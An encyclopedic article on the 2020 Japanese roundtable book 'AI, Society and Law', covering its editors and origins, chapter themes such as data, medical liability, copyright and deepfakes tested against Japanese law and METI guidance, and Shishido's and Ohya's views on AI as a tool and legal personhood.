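# "AI, Society and Law" (2020): the Japanese roundtable book co-edited by George Shishido

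## How the book was made and what it asks

*AI, Society and Law: Is a Paradigm Shift Taking Place?* is a Japanese book of expert discussions about the effect of artificial intelligence on law. The Tokyo law publisher Yuhikaku released it in August 2020. Its editors are three legal scholars and a computer scientist: George Shishido of the University of Tokyo, Takehiro Ohya of Keio University, Sōichirō Kozuka of Gakushuin University and Ichiro Satoh of the National Institute of Informatics. The book grew out of roundtables that the four held for a law journal from 2018, with guests who study or work with AI.

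*AI to Shakai to Ho* (Shishido, Ohya and colleagues, 2020) is a 368-page paperback in Japanese. CiNii, the shared catalogue of Japan's university libraries, lists it under 宍戸, 大屋 and colleagues (2020), *AIと社会と法*, and showed copies in 232 libraries in September 2025. The first of its ten chapters is about dialogue between technology and law, the next eight cover particular subjects, from trade in data to fake identities, and the last returns to the question in the subtitle.

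### From journal series to book

The discussions first appeared in Yuhikaku's quarterly law journal, *Ronkyū Jurist* (*Quarterly Jurist* in English). The series began in spring 2018 and ran for two years. No. 27, which includes an article by Ōsawa, Gotō and colleagues (2018), is the autumn 2018 issue according to library records, so the opening roundtable should be in no. 25.

A roundtable, or *zadankai*, is a moderated discussion among experts that a journal prints as an edited transcript. Japanese law journals use the form often, especially on subjects where practice is moving faster than scholarship. The business-law journal *NBL* published a panel discussion on the *Significance of and Future Outlook for Contract Guidelines for AI and Data Utilization* (2018) in June 2018, months after the *Ronkyū Jurist* series started. It later published a roundtable on AI governance, *座談会 ゴールベースのAIガバナンス*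 (2021).

Shishido described how the series worked in a short English account for the University of Tokyo in 2021. Each discussion started from a topic, and Satoh introduced suitable experts, who joined the four editors as guest speakers. The guests had backgrounds as AI researchers or practitioners. Shishido was the facilitator, a role he described as keeping time while the others talked. He did not name the guests, but he mentioned discussions with "experts from each area", so some of them may have been specialist lawyers.

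Satoh was deliberately included among the editors. Shishido thought legal scholars needed a qualified technologist who could explain the state of the art in terms lawyers understand, then discuss its effect on society and law with them on common ground. A briefing from an outside expert would not have allowed that discussion. Satoh had already worked alongside lawyers in the government's discussions on revising the Personal Information Protection Law, Japan's main data protection statute. Shishido gives him all the credit for whatever the book achieves as a dialogue between the two disciplines.

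The articles in the series also introduced legal scholars, who were paying attention to AI in 2018, to the technology and to international moves to regulate it. Shishido hoped the finished book would in turn introduce people who build or use AI to legal thinking.

The editors finished their work in 2020, as the coronavirus was spreading. By then the earliest discussions were two years old, and Shishido presents the book partly as a record of developments as they happened. The book was published more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the discussions are mostly about what Ohya calls specialised AI, meaning systems built for one use, such as reading medical images.

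### The four editors

Shishido is a constitutional lawyer whose University of Tokyo profile, *SHISHIDO George*, also lists information law among his research interests. He explained the link between the two fields in *Never Forget the Why*, a University of Tokyo interview from November 2017. He regards the Constitution as infrastructure for running a society democratically. It works only if people can get information about politics and express themselves freely, so the laws that govern information directly affect democracy. He has advised many government committees and industry groups on both subjects.

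Ohya's field, legal philosophy, is further from practice. At a symposium in December 2018, he warned his audience against bringing him real legal problems, which he said would be like asking a medical researcher who studies cancer cells to look at a child's cold (Ohya 2018, *自律・代理・信頼*, "Autonomy, Agency, Trust"). In a 2024 interview with Suzuki, *法哲学の視点でAIを考える* ("Thinking about AI from the Standpoint of Legal Philosophy"), he explained that most legal scholars start from an existing law and argue about how to interpret it. A legal philosopher asks what a right is, or what interpretation is, and can also argue about what the law ought to be. Ohya thinks this is why governments wanted people like him in discussions of AI, where participants had to work out concepts for things that did not exist yet.

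Kozuka's background is in private law and business. The OECD's speaker page, *Souichirou Kozuka*, lists his specialities as commercial law, corporate law, and law and technology. ECGI's profile, *Professor Souichirou Kozuka*, adds maritime, air and space law and stresses his comparative approach. AI was central to his research while the series was running. Under *小塚 荘一郎*, the national research-grant database KAKEN records a project he led from 2019 to 2021 on how legal scholarship should engage with industrial innovation, with the use of AI on satellite data as its case study. It also lists his 2019 book *AIの時代と法* ("Law in the Age of AI").

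The permanent members covered constitutional law, legal theory, commercial law and computing. None of the three lawyers specialises in criminal, labour or medical law, although the discussions extended to all three. Shishido praises Ohya and Kozuka as debaters who are not afraid to go beyond their own fields, and the format plainly depended on that. As a result, a remark about employment, for example, may come from a scholar who does not usually write about it.

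### Japan between 2018 and 2020

The series joined a legal debate about AI that was already under way in Japan. Nishimura (2020), in *法的判断への人工知能の応用と、法学にとってのその意義* ("Applying AI to Legal Judgment, and What It Means for Legal Scholarship"), dates the rise of that debate to around 2017, during what Japanese writers call the third AI boom. Akemi Yokota (2019), in *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*, a review of a 2018 volume on AI and the Constitution, recalls that books on AI and its legal problems came out one after another between 2016 and 2018. Yuhikaku itself had published Fujita (2018), *自動運転と法* ("Automated Driving and Law"), in January 2018.

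In the same months, a council at Japan's Cabinet Office, with Ohya as a member, drew up the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a statement of how society should develop and use the technology. By December 2018, the law firm Nishimura & Asahi was explaining the seven planned principles to clients in its newsletter on robots and AI, *ロボット/AI ニューズレター* (2018). The government adopted the final text in March 2019. (Ohya gives the year as 2018 in his interview with Suzuki, which fits the draft better.) The principles are soft law, meaning guidance without legal penalties of its own. Ohya says that someone who ignores a guideline risks disapproval and little else, whereas breaking a statute can bring a fine.

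In June 2019, G20 leaders met in Osaka and welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles. Shishido remembers the debate on regulating AI growing before and after that summit, in international bodies and the European Union. Kozuka published an article comparing Japanese and European initiatives on AI governance the same year.

Among the editors, Shishido, Ohya and Satoh had each taken part in government discussions of information policy, and Kozuka later chaired two ministry study groups on the metaverse. This experience is useful for judging which rules a ministry could actually write. It probably also inclines the group towards solutions that existing institutions can deliver, which is relevant when the discussion turns to whether law needs rebuilding.

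### What would count as a paradigm shift

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the phrase "paradigm shift" famous in the 1960s. He used it for episodes in which scientists replace the basic concepts of their field rather than add new results under the old ones. Shishido does not define the term in his account of the book, so its meaning for law needs some interpretation.

On a sensible reading, a paradigm shift in law would happen only if AI made a basic legal concept, such as person, fault, contract or author, unworkable and lawyers had to replace it. Most legal rules depend on these concepts, and lawyers routinely extend them without such a shift. Courts apply old rules to new machines, and legislatures pass statutes to fill gaps. A new AI statute would not be enough to prove a paradigm shift, since its drafters might use only existing concepts.

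Tarō Suizu (2022), in *企画趣旨*, an introduction to a law-journal issue on AI and civil law, explains why people might expect AI to cause this sort of trouble. Earlier computer systems followed judgments that people had made. Present-day AI is usually described as learning from enormous amounts of data and reaching judgments itself, so some call it autonomous as well as automatic. Civil law, however, centres on persons and their acts. If a decision that causes harm is not clearly any person's act, the rules lack what they normally apply to.

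In *AI and Law*, a short essay for Keio University, Ohya gives the example of a fully autonomous car that causes an accident, and asks who should compensate the victim. Ohya also asks whether there is any point in punishing the car, or the AI inside it, if the car had learned from incorrect data.

One answer is to extend existing legal concepts. Japan's compensation statute for motor accidents already places liability on the "operator", roughly the person who puts a car on the road for their own benefit, whether or not they were driving. Fujita includes a chapter on applying operator liability to automated driving. The owner of a driverless car can be an operator in this sense, so the victim has someone to claim against without any change to the basic concepts. Punishment is harder, because prosecutors could look for a human who was careless with the training data but might find that nobody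 was careless enough to deserve a conviction.

The other answer is that law needs a new concept, and the obvious candidate is legal personhood for the AI itself. Ohya considers this possibility in a later paper, *AGI と社会と人類と* ("AGI, Society and Humankind"), on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not limited to particular tasks. He separates two grounds for personhood. A being may have it because of what it essentially is, or lawmakers may grant it because doing so has good consequences. He also asks whether the idea of an individual makes sense for AGI spread across a network.

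His distinction makes the test less clear-cut. Companies have long been legal persons, largely for convenience. If lawmakers gave an AI system the same status so that it could hold insurance and pay damages, they would arguably be stretching an old concept again. Recognising AI as a person for its own sake would be a much clearer break. The answer can also differ by field. The concept of an operator may be easy to apply to driverless cars, while the concept of an author may be hard to apply to machine-made pictures.

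This way of putting the question fits how Shishido thinks. In the 2017 University of Tokyo interview, a few months before the series began, he complained that people propose new or looser laws whenever a new technology arrives. He wanted them to ask first what existing law covers, what is really new in the situation, and where the law falls short. Otherwise, he said, the discussion "will end up being superficial". Someone who works through those questions in order will find many gaps that need only modest repair, and will accept a paradigm shift only where repair fails.

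The title leaves the matter open too. The Japanese subtitle, *paradaimu shifuto wa okiru ka*, is closer to "will a paradigm shift occur?" than to the English "is a paradigm shift taking place?". The library catalogue also records a second English title, "Transformation of the laws under society with artificial intelligence", which drops the question and presupposes some transformation.

### How to read a roundtable

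The roundtable format suits an open question. Four people with different training can take up a new subject every few months, and when a lawyer makes a wrong assumption about what a system does, an engineer can correct it on the same page. The format also preserves disagreements that a co-written article would smooth over. Shishido notes that legal debate about AI has much in common with work on privacy and copyright, and he credits the discussions with making clear that AI affects every area of law, including criminal, competition and labour law. A single author would have struggled to show that range with any authority.

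A roundtable is poorly suited to sustained proof. Speakers don't have to define their terms at the start and keep to them for ten chapters, or answer the best objection before moving on. When a point goes unchallenged, it may have persuaded everyone, or the speakers may have run out of time. The transcript was also edited, so it is a poor guide to how firmly a speaker held a view in the room. Claims in the book therefore belong to the people who made them, and "the book argues" is usually too strong.

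This applies especially to Shishido, because a moderator asks questions to make other people talk. For example, Fukuda chairs a roundtable from December 2018 (Fukuda and Nakagawa 2018, in *AI技術文明の基層２*). He opens by asking Nakagawa for general remarks and then for points on each of the four papers, and he tells the speakers that they will reply afterwards. This opening doesn't show what Fukuda himself thinks about AI and law. In October 2023, Shishido was a speaker in a discussion moderated by Takahiro Nakajima and published as Kim, Shishido and colleagues (2023), *座談会「AIと法」* ("Roundtable: AI and Law"). His remarks there are much better evidence of his opinions than a prompt he gave as moderator.

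His 2021 account of the book needs similar care. He writes that the book has demonstrated the role law should play and the need for lawyers to renew their discipline. He knows the material as well as anyone, but he signed the account alone, and his three co-editors might have drawn a different lesson from the same ten discussions.

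## How the chapters test existing law

The ten chapter titles, such as "Medical Support", show which fields Shishido and colleagues chose to test but not what the speakers concluded. The legal problem in each field is easier to establish from statutes, court rulings and government guidance, some of it much newer than the book.

The fullest recent treatment of liability for AI is the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI released Version 1.0 on 9 April, after a study group of legal and technical experts discussed the issues and the public commented for about a month. Japan has few court decisions on harm involving AI, and METI had heard that companies were hesitating to develop or adopt AI because they did not know who would have to pay for such harm.

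The guidance is not binding. METI writes that it "does not establish new rules" and that courts might not adopt its views. The guidance applies existing tort law, which covers compensation for harm even between strangers, to seven invented cases. METI doesn't call for legislation, though it hopes the discussion will eventually help make new rules.

The book opens with a chapter on dialogue between technology and law, which requires both sides to agree first on what they mean by AI. Yusuke Inoue warned in *医療におけるＡＩ関連技術の利活用に伴う倫理的・法的・社会的課題の研究* (fiscal 2018), the overview of a health ministry research project on medical AI, that doctors as well as patients lacked a shared understanding of the term. METI considers AI difficult to define strictly, so it sorts systems by their use. Assistive AI helps a person who still makes the final decision, while substitutive AI decides in that person's place.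 The same customer-service chatbot could be either, depending on how it is used.

### Data and contract

The second chapter, on trade in data, tests the concept of ownership. Under the Civil Code people own tangible things, so a factory can own the server that stores its sensor readings without owning the readings. This matters more with AI, because records that are worth little individually can be worth a lot as training material, and they can be copied without removing the original. Businesses handle this by contract. METI has published model guidance for such contracts since June 2018 and added a checklist in February 2025. But a contract binds only its parties, so a supplier whose data reaches a third party needs some other ground for a claim, such as trade secret protection.

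Japan has a separate statute for personal data. Tanaka, Wachi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Japan*, a law firm's guide to the country's AI law, that businesses must tell people what they use their data for and may not acquire sensitive information without consent. Developers who gather training data from the web can hardly know whose records they are collecting. The Personal Information Protection Commission nevertheless applied the existing rules to OpenAI in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. It warned the company to keep sensitive data out of what it collected for machine learning and to state in Japanese what it used personal data for.

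Smart contracts, the subject of the third chapter, are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically when set conditions are met. They often run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single party can easily alter. Under contract law, courts look for what the parties intended and can release someone who agreed by mistake or under deception, but the program makes the payment anyway. Hasegawa (2020), in *スマートコントラクトによる契約と伝統的契約理論* ("Smart Contracts and Traditional Contract Theory"), treats this as a disturbance of traditional theory and asks whether code is law. It need not be in ordinary cases, because a judge can treat the code as evidence of the agreement, or as a way of performing it, and order repayment if the agreement was void. The difficulty of recovering the money from an anonymous recipient is mainly practical.

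None of that requires AI. The harder contract cases come from systems that choose what to tell a customer. In METI's example, a company selling online courses uses an AI agent for customer support, and a customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy. The company's files list the course as ineligible, but the agent finds a web page suggesting that the subsidy applies widely, answers yes and recommends buying. METI treats the false answer as a possible tort by the company, which has a duty to describe its products correctly. If the agent was only an aid, an employee may be at fault for relying on the answer, or the company for having too few people to check. If the agent was a substitute, fault depends on whether the company designed the process properly, for example by sending subsidy questions to a human.

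Suizu points out that parts of civil law assume nobody can predict one person's preferences accurately enough to tailor an offer to them, but AI can. For instance, a seller might use a pitch that would not mislead an average consumer but targets one buyer's known weaknesses. A court could probably take that into account under existing doctrines of deception, but it would need to know how the system had profiled the buyer.

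### Medicine and professional liability

The fourth and fifth chapters cover medical support and the liability of professionals. In his own teaching text, Ohya gives an example that fits both topics, in which an AI analysing an X-ray overlooks the shadow of a cancer and the attending doctor misses it too.

The patient would probably sue the doctor first. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, negligence means that someone could have foreseen the harm and breached a duty to avoid it. Courts measure a professional against a reasonable member of the same profession. In a December 2018 notice, the health ministry told doctors that they remain responsible for the final judgment when they use diagnostic software, so the X-ray system is assistive in METI's terms.

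None of METI's seven cases is medical. In the closest one, a lawyer relies on an AI's legal analysis without checking it and loses because several of the precedents don't exist. METI thinks the lawyer would be unlikely to escape liability, and that using AI doesn't change the standard of care. By analogy, the doctor is negligent if a reasonable doctor in the same position would have seen the shadow. The analogy is imperfect because the lawyer could have looked up each precedent and got a definite answer, whereas a doctor checking the AI can only look at the same image again. If a competent colleague could also have missed the cancer, the doctor may not be at fault.

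Yuichiro Sato (not the book's co-editor, Ichiro Satoh) examines almost the same case in *ＡＩを用いた仮定医療過誤に関する研究* ("A Study of Hypothetical Medical Malpractice Involving AI", fiscal 2018). A CT scan after kidney cancer surgery shows a lung tumour, which both the radiologist and the diagnostic software miss. Sato compares this with a version in which the software flags the tumour and the doctors ignore the warning. The doctors are negligent in that version, but it is unclear whether their fault is missing the tumour or disregarding the warning. If it is missing the tumour, they are equally at fault when the software misses it too. If it is disregarding the warning, they did not commit that fault in the first case, and the blame may move to the hospital for installing an inadequate system or to the vendor for making one.

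Sato turns to a Tokyo District Court ruling of February 2011 to choose between these readings. A trainee doctor had prescribed 900 mg a day of a drug for a patient who should have received 180 mg. The pharmacists dispensed it without querying the dose, and the patient died. The pharmacists argued that they had trusted the hospital's ordering system to warn of overdoses. But the system checked only each single dose, and the excess came from giving the drug three times a day. The court accepted that staff may rely on such a system if they understand its functions and what it checks, and have good reason, such as technical assurance, to believe that it works. These pharmacists had merely assumed that it checked daily totals, so the court held them liable along with the doctor.

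Sato doubts that anyone could meet this standard with deep learning, because medical staff cannot fully understand how the system works. On his reading, the doctor would still be at fault for the miss. He presents this as a thought experiment and leaves open whether the ruling should apply to AI. The ruling could also be read less strictly. The pharmacists were wrong about which doses the system checked, and a doctor can learn which lesions an AI covers and how often it misses them without understanding its internal calculations.

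Another difficulty is that people may pay less attention when they work with advanced AI, as research in cognitive science suggests. A participant in METI's study group therefore questioned whether courts should immediately find professionals negligent for failing to notice an AI's error. Courts could instead ask whether the professionals chose and used the AI sensibly. This would change what courts examine, but they would still be judging professional care.

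If the doctor was negligent, the patient can usually claim against the hospital, either as employer under Article 715 or for breach of the treatment contract. The hospital may also be at fault for its own decisions. METI suggests that managers at a haulage company could be negligent if they ordered drivers always to follow an AI route planner. A hospital that told doctors not to spend time re-reading scans the AI had cleared would be in a similar position.

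A claim against the maker is harder. Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, but a product has to be a manufactured or processed movable. Tanaka and colleagues explain that AI software alone therefore falls outside the Act, while a physical device with AI built in can qualify. The patient's rights could depend on whether the hospital bought a scanner with the AI inside or subscribed to a program. No reasonable interpretation seems likely to treat a program as a movable, so closing this gap requires legislation. The European Union's revised directive already counts software as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law.

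The patient could still sue the software maker for ordinary negligence. METI expects makers of assistive AI to explain its limits clearly and, where users can't easily control a risk, to design against it. Once a maker has done so, courts will usually hold the person who made the final judgment responsible. In 2018 the Fukushima District Court rejected a claim against the manufacturers of a car navigation system that had directed a driver down an overgrown lane, because the driver should have judged the road himself. But makers of medical equipment don't always escape liability. In 2002 the Tokyo High Court found that the manufacturer of a blood pump for a heart-lung machine had failed to give users important information.

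The patient's case is weakest on proof, because the patient has to prove negligence or a defect while the hospital and the developer hold most of the records. A court can order them to produce documents, but they may object that the contents are technical secrets, and the court then weighs secrecy against the need for the evidence. Japanese courts have sometimes inferred a defect when a product behaved abnormally in ordinary use and caused harm. That inference is hard to draw from a missed tumour, since even a good detection system misses some.

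Causation is a separate problem. METI imagines a user who bought an inspection system that detects 70% of faults when they should have bought one that detects 90%. If the systems were detecting tumours, the weaker one would miss 30 in every 100 and the better one 10, so the better one would have caught at least 20 of those 30. The chance that it would have caught a typical one of the 30 is therefore at least two in three. Courts require "a high degree of probability", and two in three may not be enough.

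Even then, the patient has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. Existing medical law helps because courts have awarded consolation damages for losing a substantial possibility of survival when they could not find that proper treatment would have saved the patient. METI advises caution about extending this approach to AI cases generally, but a missed cancer is already a medical case.

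The concepts of negligence and causation therefore still apply in the X-ray example, mainly to the doctor and the hospital. Inoue similarly concluded in fiscal 2018 that AI was unlikely to create entirely new problems immediately under existing medical law, though harder policy choices might come later. But the patient may have no claim against anyone if the doctor's reading was reasonable and the software was as good as it should have been.

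### Authorship and work

The sixth chapter covers copyright, where AI tests the concept of the author. The Copyright Act protects creative expressions of thoughts or feelings, and a system that generates a picture without meaningful human input has no thoughts or feelings to express. Tanaka and colleagues report that copyright does not protect such pictures, but that a person who uses AI as a tool can be the author of the result.

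The Agency for Cultural Affairs set out how to tell the difference in March 2024. It looks for creative intention and creative contribution, which depends on factors like how detailed the instructions were, how many attempts the person made and how they selected among the results. Simply prompting the system, for example with one sentence, isn't enough, but someone who writes twenty precise instructions and rejects dozens of drafts has a good argument. This approach clearly stretches an existing concept, although the boundary is vague.

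Training raises the opposite issue, because developers copy works that already have authors. Article 30-4 of the Act permits copying for information analysis when the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in the work. This exception often allows a language model's developer to copy text without asking every writer for permission.

Patent law has been less flexible. In May 2024, in a case about an AI system called DABUS, the Tokyo District Court held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The Intellectual Property High Court upheld the result in January 2025. The District Court thought the legislature should decide how to treat inventions made by AI.

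The title of the seventh chapter is a question about whether AI and robots will replace labour. In employment law, the narrower question is whether replacement justifies dismissal. The threshold for dismissing employees in Japan is high, and Tanaka and colleagues conclude that an employer cannot immediately dismiss someone just because AI can do the job. This protects current employees but does little for people who would have been hired later, since an employer can leave posts empty as workers retire.

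AI can also influence pay without replacing anyone. IBM Japan's union complained to the Tokyo labour relations commission about the company's use of its Watson system in salary decisions. Under a settlement in August 2024, IBM Japan disclosed the factors the system considered and how they related to the criteria in its wage rules. It also agreed to give details of the AI's proposals when needed to address concerns about a poor evaluation. The union got this through ordinary labour relations procedures, but a settlement sets no precedent, and workers without a union would find it harder to get the same information.

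### Security and identity

The eighth chapter uses cybersecurity to test how much care an organisation owes when someone else is the direct wrongdoer. METI draws on two Supreme Court rulings about cash machines. In the 1993 case, an unauthorised person used a genuine card and the correct PIN. The card's magnetic stripe held the PIN in a code that a commercially available reader could break. The court still upheld the bank's disclaimer, partly because breaking the code took some knowledge of computers. In 2003 it added that a bank must take care across the whole system to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible.

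AI tools that help people write attack software weaken the 1993 reasoning, since an attacker now needs less knowledge. The 2003 test adapts more easily because what is possible changes over time, and a bank can also use better defences. The legal concept is still reasonable care, but defences that an organisation has kept unchanged for ten years may no longer be reasonable.

These cases are also relevant to the ninth chapter, which is about fakes and the identification of people and information. A cash machine checks a card and a number but not who is holding the card. A convincing imitation of someone's face or voice creates the same difficulty for people who used to trust what they saw or heard.

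Celebrities in Japan have a right of publicity, which protects the power of their name or image to attract customers. The Supreme Court recognised it in 2012, in a dispute over photographs of a singer. METI considers a case in which a clothing company generates pictures for an advertisement and unknowingly picks one that closely resembles a famous person. The image generator's developer had trained it on roughly a billion images without celebrity labels. Nobody photographed the celebrity for the advertisement, so it is unclear whether the picture counts as their image. It is also unclear whether anyone was negligent, because a user can't compare every output with every well-known face.

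The case is easier if the company knowingly uses the resemblance to sell clothes, because it then has little defence. A developer that trains a system on named celebrities and advertises it as a way to make pictures of them may also be liable. METI cites a 2001 ruling against a karaoke equipment lessor that had failed to check whether its customer had a copyright licence. According to METI's minutes, one member objected at the study group's January 2026 meeting that a karaoke lessor chooses its customers, whereas an AI company serves the general public. On this view, an AI company's main duty would be to make infringement less likely.

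Someone who isn't famous has no commercial image to protect from a fake video, and would need to rely on the broader personal right against misuse of their likeness, or on defamation. Extending private law won't solve the problem of fabricated news reports that identify nobody, because a tort claim requires someone whose protected interests have been infringed.

### The closing chapter

The final chapter returns to the possibility of a paradigm shift. In his teaching text, Ohya notes that people constantly predict that existing legal systems will become useless. He answers that law has been changing itself for 2,500 years, since the Twelve Tables of republican Rome. Shishido adds in his 2021 account that, as long as AI remains a human tool, society must preserve values such as freedom and fairness.

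In METI's guidance, substitutive AI poses the strongest challenge to existing concepts. METI would accept such an AI if leaving decisions to it brings benefits that are hard to achieve with human involvement, and if it is accurate and safe enough, for example by matching a reasonable person's work. Since no person decides the individual case, a court asks whether the business built and ran the whole process properly, rather than whether someone decided the case carefully. A business that did so has no duty to catch every mistake, and the victim of a remaining mistake may go uncompensated.

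At the January 2026 meeting, one study group member thought a business might be held liable for an AI agent's wrong answer even if the business had taken every care. That would be liability without fault, which Article 709 does not provide for. METI kept negligence as the test in the published version.

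## Shishido on responsibility, rights and governance

Shishido's answer to the book's question depends on AI remaining a "tool" of humans. In his 2021 account, he made this a condition for preserving freedom and fairness and for renewing the law to do so. He allows for AI that learns and reasons better than people, as long as it still serves human purposes. He didn't say what should happen if it stopped doing so.

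The tool premise is the view that AI is legally an instrument, so people or their organisations are responsible for its use. Shishido mentions it only briefly when describing the book. His fuller arguments appear in an earlier volume, a 2023 roundtable and 2024 submissions to government, and he may have argued differently in the book.

### The 2018 volume

Shishido was already writing about these questions when the *Ronkyū Jurist* series began. In April 2018, Yuhikaku published "Robots, AI and Law" (Yanaga and Shishido 2018, *Robot / AI to Ho*), a collection by 13 jurists. His opening chapter in the Japanese text (宍戸, 工藤 and colleagues 2018) includes a section on whether robots and AI will cause a paradigm shift in law.

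He also discussed whether "robot and AI law" should be a separate field, but kept the book neutral on the question. He thought the answer depended on deeper disagreements about legal scholarship, such as how much it should preserve its traditions. In a footnote he cited a bleaker view from the legal scholar Takato Natsui, who wrote in 2017 that "strong AI" would belong to the realm of the gods and that humans could not control it by law. If Natsui is right, the condition in Shishido's 2021 account would eventually fail, however well the laws were drafted.

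Two other contributors disagreed about law's picture of the individual. Ohya treated the law's link between will, act and responsibility as a fiction that AI calls into question. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer, asked how law could keep its traditional picture of the individual while admitting that the picture is partly fictional. Shishido advised readers to compare the two chapters. His later remarks seem closer to Yamamoto's.

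Yamamoto, Shishido and Kozuka met again in a 2021 discussion with Hiroki Habuka and Tatsuhiko Inatani, published in the *Journal of Law and Information System* (Habuka, Inatani and colleagues, 2021). Inatani and Shishido later joined METI's study group on civil liability for AI.

### Responsibility and agency

Shishido set out the tool premise most fully in a roundtable on AI and law at the University of Tokyo on 18 October 2023. The other speakers were Fujio Toriumi, who researches AI and social media, and Kim Hang, a historian of political thought at Yonsei University in Seoul. The moderator, the philosopher Takahiro Nakajima, asked whether Japanese lawyers were working on a conceptual breakthrough comparable to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Shishido admitted that they had not done enough.

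He then suggested starting from existing law and classifying AI as a tool, so that responsibility for using it would ultimately fall on a human. He wanted the law to make clear whether that would be the developer, the company that used the system, an individual user or an employee.

Choosing among them is hard. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan because a screening system learned from biased data. If AI is a tool, the bank can't blame the system, but that doesn't settle whether the bank, the employee or the developer should pay. METI's study group considered a similar case, in which AI refused transactions. METI's summary from January 2026 includes the view that liability must ultimately rest on what humans, such as developers or users, did. It also includes the view that users should not escape liability just because they can't see how the AI reached its decision.

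Shishido next suggested extending agency law (*dairi*) to AI. Under Article 99 of the Civil Code, a contract that an agent makes within their authority directly binds the person they represent. Extending this rule is attractive because a company that lets an AI system order parts in its name shouldn't be able to escape the contract because no employee approved that particular order.

The analogy is harder to apply when the agent exceeds its authority. A company that allows a clerk to order 1,000 parts may still be bound when the clerk orders 10,000, if the seller had good reason to believe that the clerk had authority. In some cases the seller can instead make the clerk perform the contract or pay damages. An AI system has no money and can't be a defendant, so lawmakers would have to drop the remedy against the agent or direct it at someone else. Agency law also assumes that the agent is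 a person, which an AI system is not. Shishido's proposal therefore makes most sense as a way to borrow the rules that bind the principal without giving the AI any legal status.

The current rules don't cover AI directly, so the law would have to be extended. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese foundation that works on digital policy, explains that AI agents are not legal subjects and that the Civil Code's provisions on agents do not apply to them as such. Responsibility for what they do falls on the people or companies that develop, provide or use them. Makiko Kimura had already examined the problem in the 2018 volume's chapter on contracts, comparing American and German thinking on whether a computer can be an agent.

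Shishido said that if humans bear the responsibility and enjoy the benefits of AI, someone has to explain what it means for responsibility to belong to a human. He didn't think lawyers could do this alone. He thought it would take philosophy, technical knowledge and an understanding of what the public considers right, and he complained that Japan had no place where people could discuss all of these together.

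### Nakajima's objection

Nakajima took up the question immediately, arguing that responsibility depends on an idea of the person that comes from the Enlightenment of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It describes a powerful individual who can own things, perhaps including their own body. He did not believe this idea could survive two world wars unchanged. He wanted scholars to redefine the human being first, then ask what responsibility such a being can have.

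This is a serious problem for the tool premise because a tool needs a user who is in control. Earlier in the discussion, Toriumi said recommendation systems choose articles people are likely to click on, whether or not they need to read them. He thought people were, in a sense, already being manipulated. If so, AI may partly direct the people who are supposed to be using it as a tool.

In his first reply, Shishido suggested that when people can't immediately say what a human being is, they can look at how governments and companies have actually run human society and how constitutions regulate that. Lawyers can then ask whether AI would improve public services or democratic decisions, which he admitted were easier questions for them to handle. This doesn't solve Nakajima's problem, but courts and ministries can't wait for philosophers to agree before making decisions.

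He came closer to an answer later, when he separated two meanings of *jinkaku*, the Japanese word for both personality and legal personhood. One is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, which companies also have. The other concerns a living being who bleeds when cut and whose dignity others can injure. Nineteenth-century law used a single concept for both and assumed that people were rational. Shishido agreed with Nakajima that the two meanings had since diverged. He thought that with the arrival of AI, the law might reunite them, separate them further or rethink them. His distinction is close to Ohya's between two grounds for legal personhood, though Shishido did not recommend personhood for AI on either ground.

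Kim objected more directly to the premise that AI is a tool. He compared the modern view of responsibility to a game of catch, in which one person throws and another catches, so an observer can say who did what. He preferred the image of a tug-of-war, in which everyone on the rope moves with everyone else. He argued, and Shishido agreed, that treating AI as a tool returns us to the game-of-catch view.

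He then made his boldest suggestion, that AI might allow society to govern overlapping interests in the same land in their full complexity again. Before modern law, a lord might hold a mountain while villagers had the right to gather firewood on it. Modern law simplified such arrangements into relations between separate persons, partly because nobody could process all the information involved. Restoring the complexity would change the basic concept of a self-contained holder of rights, which would count as a paradigm shift. Shishido offered this only as a possibility and didn't explain how a court would decide a dispute under such a system.

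### Ohya's alternative

Ohya had proposed a different relationship between people and AI in his talk of 15 December 2018. He started from the legal distinction between persons, who can decide and act, and things, which are subject to persons. Owners may have to pay for the harm done by a pet they fail to control, but nobody is responsible for the harm done by a volcano.

Ohya argues that responsibility also affects behaviour before any harm occurs. People who expect to pay for harm take care to avoid it, as long as they can foresee the results of their actions and have a real alternative. This gives one answer to the question Shishido later raised in 2023. Making a user pay for an AI error that nobody could have foreseen would compensate the victim, but the user would learn little except to buy insurance or avoid AI.

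Ohya thought that society had become too complicated for people to make such predictions without help. Companies can anticipate what people want, and governments can steer people towards better choices, but he worried about who would hold either to account. European data protection law gives individuals more control over their data, but it also leaves them with decisions they may not be able to make well.

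His solution was to strengthen the individual with AI. He imagined an assistant like Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who satisfies his employer Bertie Wooster's wishes before Bertie has worked them out. Jeeves has a reason to serve Bertie well because Bertie pays him and can dismiss him. A person with an electronic Jeeves would become more like a manager, checking and adjusting the assistant instead of making every choice.

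Ohya then asked whether the law could treat a human and their AI support as one individual. He pointed out that the legal individual has never simply been a human body. In the past, a male head of household represented his whole family to outsiders. Ohya imagined someone who has decided to boycott a company and whose AI reminds them of this when they pick up one of its products. Whether they put the product back or buy it anyway, he said, the decision is still theirs. He would say the same of advice based on preferences they had never noticed in themselves, if they had a real opportunity to check and correct it.

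Ohya therefore puts AI partly inside the legal person, whereas Shishido treats it as a tool outside the person. Both keep a human responsible, but Ohya has to change the concept of the person to do so, and so he goes further towards meeting Nakajima's demand. The comparison with Jeeves is the weak point, because most people would get their assistant from a company and would struggle to tell whether it recommended a product because it suited them or because the seller had paid. Ohya accepted that someone would have to supervise these companies, but thought this would be easier than the alternatives, since each person would only have to manage their own assistant's behaviour.

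### Rights, data and public services

Shishido is more specific about governance than about personhood. In the 2023 discussion he cited the statement from that May's G7 summit in Hiroshima, which called for the governance of new technologies to keep developing in line with democratic values. He added that these values had changed along with technology and society, giving the growth of data privacy as an example. The freedom and fairness in his 2021 account therefore don't have to keep exactly the legal form they have now.

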